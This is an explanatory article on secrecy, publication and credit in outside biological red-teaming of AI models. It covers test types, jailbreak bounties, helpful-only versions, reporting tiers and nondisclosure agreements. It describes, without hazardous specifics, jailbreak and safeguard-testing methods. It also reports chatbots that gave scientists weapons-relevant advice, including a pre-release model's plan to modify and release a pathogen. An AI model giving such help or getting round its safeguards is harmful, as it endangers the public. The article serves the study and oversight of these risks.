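# Secrecy, publication and credit in joint AI-biology red-teaming projects

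## How joint AI-biology testing projects work

In joint AI-biology red teaming, a company that trains large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) brings in outside biologists, testing organisations and government bodies to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic gives two reasons for this emphasis: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheap DNA synthesis and ready-made laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers that used to act as a passive defence.

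Results from joint AI-biology testing are commercially sensitive before a model launches, and afterwards they are evidence about a product on general sale. A few of them, in enough detail, would help someone trying to cause the kind of harm being tested for. Who may see or publish a given result depends a good deal on who took part in the project and at what stage the result appeared.

### The four parties

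Until launch, nobody outside the company can use the model without the developer's permission. The developer also holds versions it will never sell and the results of its own tests. Deep expertise in biology and knowledge of real adversaries are harder to find inside an AI company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts that outside testing may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise.

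Evaluators are outside organisations that test models. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, has assessed several models before release. It writes its own test questions and keeps some of them private. The three SecureBio staff scientists who questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a combined 36 years of laboratory work in virology and microbiology. METR, another evaluator, mainly studies whether models can act autonomously, but it has also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing dangerous capabilities.

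Contracted experts are individual scientists whom a developer or evaluator pays to probe a model. They know how laboratory procedures go wrong, which published protocols often leave out. They also have the least independent standing, because they work without an institution's test suite or publication policy.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can draw on intelligence about threats. Anthropic writes that governments know more than companies do about the plans and intentions of hostile actors, and that it has benefited from voluntary testing with both institutes. Because the testing is voluntary, the institutes depend on developers' cooperation for early access and have a reason to keep them willing to take part.

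### The kinds of test

NTI (2026), a security non-profit that convenes a working group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, points out that a test can help evaluators judge different things depending on its design: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how much it helps a human. None of these designs directly measures biological risk.

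Question benchmarks are the cheapest way to measure capability. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work that 57 expert virologists helped to write, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it, higher than every human expert who had sat the test. SecureBio also runs a harder set, World Class Bio, which has 96 questions with free-form answers that a grader marks against a rubric.

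An agentic task gives the model tools, such as web search and a programming environment, and a piece of work to finish. One SecureBio suite, ABLE, has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow. In another, ReproBAIT, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper alone. OpenAI's model recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance on ReproBAIT, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. These tests run automatically, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims from automated testing alone, because it does not resemble the way people use a model.

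Expert probing, in which scientists talk to the model at length and judge its responses, can catch some of what tests with answer keys miss. During SecureBio's roughly 22 hours with GPT-5.5, one expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched a study that was still unpublished. However, this result comes from one conversation with one expert and is hard for anyone else to repeat.

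In uplift studies, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each performs. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to plan a hypothetical weapons acquisition, and biodefence experts graded their work. The groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher. Anthropic's laboratory pilot, which had eight participants and used basic protocols, showed no uplift. Uplift studies come closest to testing whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they are slow, and researchers have to choose tasks that are not themselves harmful.

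Safeguard red teaming tests whether a determined user can get past a model's defences. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals, or keep pressing over many turns to get it to comply. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI opened a "bug bounty" in which selected researchers look for a single jailbreak strategy that works across a series of biological safety challenges. A simpler check is to count refusals. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

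In a methodology review, outside reviewers read the developer's methods and results and recommend changes, but don't run any experiments themselves. OpenAI chose this method for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the central experiment was to retrain the model to gain dangerous skills, and few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for that. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed the experiment in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR published its own summary in October 2025.

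OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, in which an outside team applies its own methods; methodology reviews; and "subject-matter expert probing". For the probing, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that does not refuse, had them try their own biological scenarios from end to end, and asked them to score how much the answers would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI reserves the term "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards, whereas the AI Security Institute uses "expert red teaming" for tests of both capabilities and safeguards. The same work by a virologist could therefore carry either label, so readers learn little from a claim that a model "underwent expert red teaming" unless they know whose definition it uses.

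### One project, from contract to publication

SecureBio and CAISI both tested GPT-5.5 before its launch in 2026. The project is a good example because the developer and one of the evaluators each wrote an account of it.

A project begins with a contract. The best evidence on this stage is general and comes from the sample clauses that OpenAI attached to its November 2025 account. Outside assessors sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Evaluators therefore accept the developer's review before they know whether their results will be dull or alarming. Individual scientists may also have to settle at this point whether their participation will ever be made public.

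The developer then gives testers access to one or more pre-release checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that is still changing. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period of six weekdays. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of two Claude models got a week. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days and that full expert red teaming or an uplift study takes several weeks, so a one-week window largely determines which kinds of test are possible. To save time, the institute designs its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model. Over a four-week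 window, however, the model may change so much that the testers end up describing a version the developer never releases.

Vetting also begins at the access stage. The AI Security Institute keeps named lists of staff who may see each kind of material, and uses one code name for the company and another for the testing exercise. OpenAI says the more sensitive forms of access require strict security measures. University biologists used to discussing problems with colleagues will probably find this hard to work with, though this is inferred from the rules, not from documented complaints.

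Test results depend on how much of the model's protection the developer removes. That protection has two layers: filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI switched off the biological content filters for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, but the checkpoints could still refuse, and they did so on most of the ABLE tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little. A helpful-only model, which SecureBio calls "railfree", has neither layer and will answer any request, even a harmful one. SecureBio received a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol a couple of months later, which carried out an agentic task that the launch candidate refused outright.

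The difference matters because when a model refuses to answer, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge. If it had the knowledge, someone who later finds a jailbreak will get the answer the tester never saw. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for a helpful-only version alongside the one the developer intends to sell. For GPT-5.5, CAISI received a checkpoint with reduced refusals for its biology tests. This was more permissive than the version SecureBio describes, and neither OpenAI's account nor SecureBio's explains why. Charnock and colleagues class even helpful-only access as black-box access, because testers see the model's outputs but never its internal workings. Testers' transcripts are also more likely to contain hazardous information when the version is more permissive. Hazardous information is true information whose spread could help someone cause serious harm.

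Next the evaluator reports to the developer. SecureBio gives companies summary statistics but withholds the answers to its private tests, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its questions. It also wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. The people who could fix a weakness may not have the clearance to hear about it.

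The developer alone makes the launch decision. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe, and OpenAI's account does not describe any evaluator as having a veto. Readers usually have to infer how much an outside result affects the decision. The gpt-oss review is better documented than most, but the documentation shows only a change to an experiment, with no change to a release date.

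When a developer launches a model, it publishes a model report, also called a system card, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives SecureBio's findings in a few paragraphs and CAISI's more briefly. OpenAI writes that CAISI's testing did not indicate a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with the helpful-only version of GPT-5. The public has never had access to that version, so outside readers cannot judge how capable the baseline was. These passages credit organisations, not the scientists who did the testing. Model reports also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month, one of which corrected health-test figures affected by a faulty configuration.

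Finally, the evaluator sometimes publishes its own report. SecureBio published one on GPT-5.5 that included the individual scores. It had tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and, according to OpenAI's report, planned to rerun the tests on the released version. A developer's approval right, which is a contractual power to refuse permission for a publication, takes effect at this stage.

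### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the findings. Some assessors decline the payment. SecureBio asks for funding to cover its costs in some projects with companies and refuses it in others, and it promises to say which in every public report. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens (the units used to measure model use). It describes the free tokens it uses as significant. METR also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

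An evaluator that refuses a developer's money removes one kind of pressure, but it still needs the developer to give it access to the next checkpoint. It could plausibly lose that access if it gets a reputation for awkward publications. Public funding is a partial solution. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission tender covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but neither contract obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

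### What each profession expects to see in print

The people in these projects come from fields with different habits for sharing information. Life scientists generally expect results to be published with enough detail about the method for others to repeat them, though they make exceptions for work that could do harm. Security officials withhold information by default and share it only with people who show a need to know.

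AI-safety researchers tend to want the tests made public because the tests are the evidence for the developer's safety claims. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including how the tests work and how the results inform decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that several developers already share many such details with national institutes, so part of the dispute is about whether the public should see them too.

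The professions overlap in practice. Two STREAM authors work at SecureBio, which withholds hazardous material from its own reports and insists that developers must not redact results for being unflattering.

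## Four different reasons for withholding a result

SecureBio's rule works only if people can tell dangerous results from embarrassing ones. Partners in a testing project have four legitimate reasons to withhold information: it could help an attacker, it is a business secret, publishing it would spoil the test, or a government has classified it. These reasons differ in who is qualified to judge them, how long they last and how much of a report they can cover.

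### The four grounds

Hazard is the reason most closely tied to biology. A laboratory protocol that a model produced, or the name of the virus in a test question, might help someone plan an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* adds the "attention hazard", the risk that a report with no usable detail may still alert people to the possibility of misusing AI in this way. Judging either risk takes knowledge of biology and of real attackers. Large developers employ people with some of that knowledge, but a company doesn't acquire it by building the model. The hazard in a biological method also has no obvious end date, since a protocol that works today will probably work in ten years. Hazard can justify withholding details, but rarely a conclusion, because an attacker learns little from knowing only that a model helped with, say, three tasks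 out of ten.

Commercial confidentiality protects information a competitor could use, such as model weights, training data, unreleased features or a launch date. The developer is the best judge of what it needs to keep secret, though outsiders can often check whether its claims are plausible. Much of the reason for secrecy ends at launch, though training methods may stay valuable for years. To limit what is withheld on this basis, SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and identify confidential business information, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

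Protecting the test is a technical reason for withholding a result. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Evaluators call this contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Canada and the European Union, notes that evaluators can lower the risk by keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private. Whoever wrote the test is best placed to decide whether to withhold material, and the reason applies until the test is retired or becomes too easy to distinguish one model from another. It justifies withholding questions, answers and marking rubrics, but not the overall score or an account of how the test was built.

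Here the tasks are often withheld from the developer. SecureBio keeps a "holdout" set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them.

Classification is a legal status that only a government can confer, so a company or university biologist who considers a finding dangerous can keep quiet about it but cannot classify it. Classification lasts until the government lifts it, and people without clearance cannot check whether it was warranted. In this field, it most plausibly covers intelligence about what hostile groups are attempting and any test built on that intelligence.

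### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has its own three-level scheme for sorting test information by sensitivity. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* page dates the scheme to 18 March 2025. The scheme reflects member companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts.

| Tier | Who may see the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
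| Public | Everyone | Research question and field of biology; outline of the method; participants' expertise; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results*; techniques for raising the model's performance* |
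| Private | The developer, plus evaluators or government agencies that need the information for a decision | Specific model vulnerabilities*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk means that the right tier may depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. It also reports that some experts want extra openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim and that evidence is less sensitive. A developer that followed both pieces of advice would publish the most evidence about its reassuring results and the least about its most dangerous models. This follows from the advice as written and doesn't establish what companies have done.

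The experts also disagreed about "model enhancements", meaning the extra training or software that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Many wanted this information public, but the Forum found too little consensus and put it in the middle tier. The information helps readers tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing a general measure of effort, such as hours spent.

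### Which grounds cover which items

The case for secrecy is weakest for a named model's score. Before launch, the score may be commercially sensitive. After launch, the main argument for withholding it is that a bad score shows attackers which model is poorly protected. The Forum takes that worry seriously, but would still name a model that is already publicly available, since outside security experts can then help with the problem. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureBio's set of 542 prompts for checking whether models refuse dangerous biological questions and answer harmless ones. It names 52 models and gives their refusal rates, which range from 5.6% to 96.4%. The paper warns that an attacker need only find a capable model with a permissive policy, but an attacker could do that without the paper by putting the same question to several chatbots. Protecting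 the test is also some reason for secrecy, but only for question-by-question scores, which would let a developer see which tasks to train for.

The case for withholding is much stronger for prompts that drew out a protocol. The transcript contains both a technique for getting past the model's defences and the biological information the model gave in response. The technique loses its value once the developer has blocked it, and the Forum would allow wider sharing at that point or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. The biological information stays hazardous, so the end of that period would be a reason to release the prompts but not the answers. If the exchange took place before the model's launch, the developer may also have a commercial reason to withhold the transcript, and a government tester may have a security reason.

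There are usually two reasons to withhold benchmark questions: they may be hazardous, and publishing them could put them in training data. The BioTIER benchmark has 398 prompts on topics that a model should refuse to discuss with the general public, and 144 that are harmless by design. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, developers and verified biosecurity researchers must request access to the benchmark. Hazard may explain the restriction on the 398, but the only good reason to restrict the 144 is to keep them out of training data.

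People disagree most about publishing the finding that a released safeguard fails. The Forum would not publish an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it, and it shares even a version that names neither the model nor the method only with trusted networks. Marshall and colleagues chose differently when they found a topic on which safeguards failed almost everywhere. They place the topic in their highest-risk category, yet most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. For the four models with the best refusal rates, this topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that they wrongly answered. The paper names those four models and gives the figures, but replaces the topic's name with a code, "CA-1". Readers can therefore see how large the gap is without learning which topic to exploit, but outside biologists cannot check whether the topic deserves its rating.

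When reasons for withholding a result overlap, it is easier to use one as a pretext for another. The Forum would keep training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards", and a reader can't tell which of these would be enough alone. A government biologist who has signed a confidentiality agreement could read the data if the concern is commercial, but a competitor's promise not to copy it would be no help if the concern is misuse. A developer could similarly describe a poor safeguard score as hazardous when it is mainly worried about sales. This is an inference from incentives, not a documented case.

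Two useful checks are whether the same reason would have kept back a flattering result and whether the person giving the reason is competent to judge it. SecureBio's procedure includes the second check. Developers can flag business secrets, but SecureBio settles questions of hazard with its own list or by consulting academics, civil society and governments.

### The argument for developer control

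Developers have a serious argument that they should decide whether to publish a result. The Forum's documents contain most of the parts of this argument but don't combine them in this way.

One reason for withholding test results is that some of them reveal hazards. The Forum's tiers therefore allow wider circulation only when there is high confidence that it is safe. But an evaluator can usually remove the dangerous passages from a report and leave the rest. For instance, the evaluator can replace a sensitive set of questions with a description of how experts wrote and checked them. Hazards are therefore a much better reason to redact a report than to withhold it entirely.

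The next premise, that the developer knows its product best, is partly right. The Frontier Model Forum writes that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, and it wants outside assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. A developer knows which version the testers had, which filters were on and whether an odd result came from a faulty setting, so it has a good claim to correct factual errors before publication. But this doesn't make it an expert on pathogens, and it also has a stake in the results. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said in a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the evaluation. She was talking about who runs the tests, but the same conflict of interest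 arises when a company chooses which results to release.

Finally, a company that withholds a result can still publish it later, but it cannot take back what it has published. This is the strongest of the four reasons, but waiting can also do harm. The CA-1 gap affected models from many developers, and a private report to one of them would have left the others exposed. Irreversibility is also a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy, as the Forum's own 12-month example implies.

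If results are hazardous and publication is irreversible, it follows only that someone cautious should decide whether to publish. That could be an evaluator, a panel of biologists or a government office. The case for choosing the developer depends entirely on its knowing more than they do, and its knowledge is weakest on the biological question.

### The argument for publishing by default

Canada's AI safety institute is part of the federal innovation department, ISED. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from the opposite presumption. Its default is to "maximize transparency", with deliberate exceptions that it calls "selective disclosure".

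ISED asks evaluators to publish, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. Its main reason is that people outside the project have to make decisions using the results, and a bare score is not much use to them. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere between 74% and 89%. A rival model with a score of 87 might be no better.

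Another reason to withhold a result is that the methods are immature. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that a wider pool of reviewers could suggest improvements that a team working to a launch deadline missed. Reviewers can only do this if they see the method in some detail.

ISED's post, which is non-binding advice, lists three things to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions at risk of contamination. These cover hazard and test protection, but not commercial confidentiality or state classification. A developer that wanted to withhold something as a trade secret would have to justify that elsewhere, most likely in its contract with the evaluator.

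The level of detail also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities.

One objection is that the exceptions may leave little of the rule in biology, where dangerous datasets, successful attacks and private questions make up much of what an expert reader would want to see. ISED adds that publishing even part of a test set is risky, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators therefore have to hold back a large proportion to gain much protection. With all this withheld, ISED's public report would look rather like the Forum's. The clearest difference is over methods. ISED wants evaluators to explain the scoring method, including the instructions for human graders or the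 prompt for an automated one, while the Forum reserves in-depth methods for trusted networks unless the test is already public.

Another difficulty is that details that are harmless separately can be harmful together. ISED tells evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the information they share, but nobody can foresee every inference. Publishing by default also leaves evaluators to judge the exceptions, and they have an interest in keeping tests private because others then need them to run those tests.

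Attention hazard is a reason to publish even less, and the Forum releases its own material on AI and biological threats only after expert review. The argument is weaker than it used to be. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Many people evidently have the idea already, so a test report that merely confirms the possibility adds little to the hazard, though one that pointed to a neglected kind of attack would add more.

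### Experts disagree about what is hazardous

Both arguments assume that someone can recognise hazardous information. Qualified people can disagree widely about what is hazardous, as a New York Times report showed in April 2026 (also carried by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*). Several scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations. Some of the most striking came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. His conversations were with publicly available models, so he could name the company behind each answer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had tested an unreleased model and could not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

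Esvelt's examples included exchanges with ChatGPT about dispersal through the air, Google's Gemini about livestock diseases and Claude about a toxin. He withheld other conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share. All three companies replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biology experts had reviewed the Gemini conversations, which came from an older model, and had found only publicly available information. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said the ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do real-world harm.

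The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions, but he also worried about experienced users.

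These people are partly answering different questions. Google compared the answers with what is already on the internet, and Sanderford asked whether the text would be enough to act on. Kuhn was thinking of a trained reader who needs help with one step. A transcript could pass Google's test and fail Kuhn's, because a skilled person may need help gathering scattered public facts into a workable plan.

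If an answer adds nothing to what is already public, as the companies argue in their replies, hazard is no reason to hide it. A developer that takes this view of its public model cannot consistently cite hazard when an outside tester wants to publish a similar answer from a pre-release version. Esvelt and other scientists hope that public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer, but he considers part of his evidence too dangerous to print, so readers have to trust him on that part.

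The same report shows how hard it can be to tell when a weakness has been fixed. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. When reporters asked about the threat, Claude refused and offered to continue with an earlier version, which then went into detail. Sanderford said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. If a rule allowed publication once the developer had fixed the flaw, Esvelt and Anthropic could easily disagree about whether it had been fixed.

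Developers' products also differ widely in what they refuse. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave research tasks to 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Refusal rates ran from 1% to 62% on tasks that concealed a biological hazard, and from 7% to 74% on legitimate ones. In the BioTIER study, only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. Some developers have put little work into biological safeguards, so refusals are an imperfect guide to a company's considered opinion, but they don't suggest a shared standard.

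### BioTIER as a criterion for redaction

SecureBio writes its standard down in advance. It treats material as hazardous if it falls within the BioTIER refusal set or if outside consultation suggests it is hazardous. The set has 398 prompts in two groups. "Catastrophe Avoidance" has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to answer for practically everyone. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate work with clear potential for misuse) has 149 prompts, which SecureBio would let a model answer for verified researchers.

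Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. SecureBio developed the underlying categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other partners. The main advantage of such a list is that it predates the results, so nobody can change it to include one awkward finding, and a developer can see what it covers before agreeing to a test.

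BioTIER is still an imperfect tool for deciding what to withhold from a report. SecureBio designed it to judge what models should tell their users, and a report contains findings rather than prompts, so someone has to decide whether a given paragraph gives away the substance of a restricted answer. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' classifications involve subjective judgement, that borderline cases may remain and that the categories will need periodic review. The option of outside consultation leaves further room for discretion.

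Two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, funded the project along with several AI companies, which helped cover development costs. According to the paper, funders had no role in the categories or the prompts. Ordinary readers cannot compare a redaction with the full list, because the list is also restricted.

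## What the nondisclosure agreements say

The contracts that testers sign with developers classify material mostly by its source and by whether the model behind it is commercially available, rather than by how dangerous it is, as SecureBio's list does. OpenAI attached three excerpts from its own contracts to its November 2025 account of outside testing, and they show in some detail what testers give up in return for early access.

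OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they probably come from at least two agreements. Two excerpts bind a "Supplier" and protect "Confidential Information". The third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", protects "Proprietary Information", and begins with exceptions to an earlier passage that OpenAI did not publish. An exception in the researcher terms doesn't cover someone who signed the supplier terms. OpenAI doesn't say which testers sign which terms, so readers can work out what each set would allow, but not which one bound the biologists who tested a particular model.

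### What counts as confidential

The supplier terms make three things confidential: the terms of the agreement, the "Supplier Work Product", and any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the supplier comes across while doing the work. The supplier must keep all three secret and may use them only to do the job. OpenAI left out the definition of "Supplier Work Product", but the phrase normally means whatever a contractor makes under the contract. For a biologist, that would cover her prompts, notes, scores and final report.

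Secrecy about the terms makes the agreements' other restrictions harder to check. A tester who tells a reporter that she can't discuss something also can't show him the clause that forbids it. She can't compare her contract with that of a colleague who tested for a different company, either.

A separate supplier clause, on research publications, adds OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product the supplier created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date on which the supplier proposes to publish. The definition extends to versions and snapshots, so a launch makes only the released version public. Earlier checkpoints and helpful-only copies stay non-public unless OpenAI releases them too. OpenAI has little commercial reason to release old checkpoints and a good safety reason never to release a helpful-only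 copy.

The same clause lets the supplier use her work product for noncommercial research and teaching if she reveals nothing confidential and gets OpenAI's written approval first. But the supplier terms classify the work product itself as confidential. If both clauses belong to one contract, as the shared vocabulary suggests, she can publish very little until OpenAI gives permission.

None of the three excerpts mentions danger. An unreleased checkpoint's method for growing a virus and its spelling mistakes are equally confidential. An outsider who learns that a contract keeps a result secret therefore can't infer that anyone considered it hazardous.

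### The exceptions and the two-year limit

The supplier terms exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it properly receives from someone else who was free to share it. So a tester may repeat a finding once OpenAI publishes it in a model report, and may still use the virology she knew when she signed. An evaluator that brings its own questions can keep using them, but an unreleased model's answers to them remain confidential.

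The excerpts do not oblige OpenAI to keep testers' questions secret in return. OpenAI instead offers "zero data retention", meaning it stores no record of what testers typed or what the model replied. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it cannot always do this before launch for some new models and products.

The researcher terms are looser. Confidentiality ends two years after the tester receives each piece of information, regardless of the launch date. The exception is trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, with no fixed limit. American law broadly treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Training methods and the design of a filter could easily qualify. A virologist's opinion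 that an old checkpoint gave good advice on cell culture would be much harder to describe as a trade secret, but OpenAI could try, and few scientists would want to pay a lawyer to dispute the claim.

The researcher terms also allow noncommercial research or academic publications to include anything that came from a version OpenAI has made generally available. OpenAI described much the same practice to the Future of Life Institute, saying that evaluators who test the deployed model on their own may publish without asking, while results from the red-teaming period are under NDA or need approval.

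The agreements also make an exception for independent development, but it applies only to people who had no access to the protected information. A tester who already knows what an unreleased model can do therefore cannot use the exception, though a colleague without that access could.

The researcher terms allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This would cover a subpoena, but not a scientist who calls a public health agency because she is worried, unless a law required her to.

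### An invented example

Suppose a virologist spends a week in April 2026 with a helpful-only checkpoint of a new OpenAI model. She writes 40 prompts, and in one conversation the model solves a laboratory problem that she would have expected to delay a trained person for months. OpenAI launches the public version in June. The table shows how the plain wording of each set of terms would apply if OpenAI has given her no special permission. A court would consider the whole contract and might read it differently.

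| Date | Under the supplier terms | Under the researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | She may discuss virology she already knew, but not the model or her results | The same |
| July 2026 | Her April results are still confidential; the clauses do not deal with later work on the public version | Her April results are still confidential, but she may publish noncommercial research on the public version |
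| May 2028 | Her April results are still confidential, because the printed clauses have no time limit | She may disclose her April results, apart from any trade secrets |

Hardly anyone would expect her to talk in May, but it is less clear whether she may even say she has the job. The supplier terms make the contents of the contract confidential and don't mention its existence. But saying she has the job would reveal that OpenAI has an unreleased model ready for testing, which is information about its products, so a careful person would keep the job private.

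In July people are using the model, but she still can't describe what she found, because she tested a version that OpenAI will never sell. If she had tested the exact snapshot that went on sale, it would no longer be a Non-Public Model, but the supplier terms also list her work product as confidential, and they don't mention a launch.

Under either contract, she can probably open an ordinary account and start again. Under the supplier terms, she would be wise to write new prompts, since the original 40 may count as work product. The public version may well refuse because its filters are on. She could then report that the safeguards held against her that afternoon, but not that the underlying model had solved the problem in April, so her readers would be more reassured than she is.

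Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends after two years for both the researcher's conclusion and the model's laboratory advice, although the advice will probably be just as dangerous then. She would have to withhold the advice herself when publishing her conclusion. OpenAI may also have withdrawn the model by 2028, in which case her conclusion would mainly interest historians and people checking whether OpenAI was candid in its 2026 model report.

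These are the default rules, and OpenAI sometimes relaxes them. SecureBio's public report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes work on a railfree version, the kind of result the invented virologist must keep to herself. But SecureBio is an established organisation with its own publication policy, and a scientist working alone has much less bargaining power.

### David Relman

In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot gave him instructions for modifying a well-known pathogen to resist existing treatments, and a plan for releasing it that exploited a security lapse in a large public transport system. Relman told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that the chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask.

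He would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. He also asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name or other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

Without the company's name, readers cannot check whether the model report mentions Relman's finding, try the released product, or tell whether the company has since strengthened the safeguards. No company had to answer him in public, either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all responded to the newspaper about conversations that named their products, but no company has given a similar response to Relman's claim that the safeguards fell short, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the company's account.

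Without the pathogen's name, other virologists cannot judge whether the modification would have worked or whether a textbook already describes it. Readers are relying on Relman's considerable expertise and his judgement of hazard, but they can at least see what sort of judgement he was making. The confidentiality agreement involves no judgement about the particular case, since it would have hidden the company's name even if the chatbot had been harmless.

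Naming the company might also have been dangerous, since it would have pointed attackers to a weakly protected product. But Relman didn't give this reason, and the newspaper named the companies behind several other troubling conversations.

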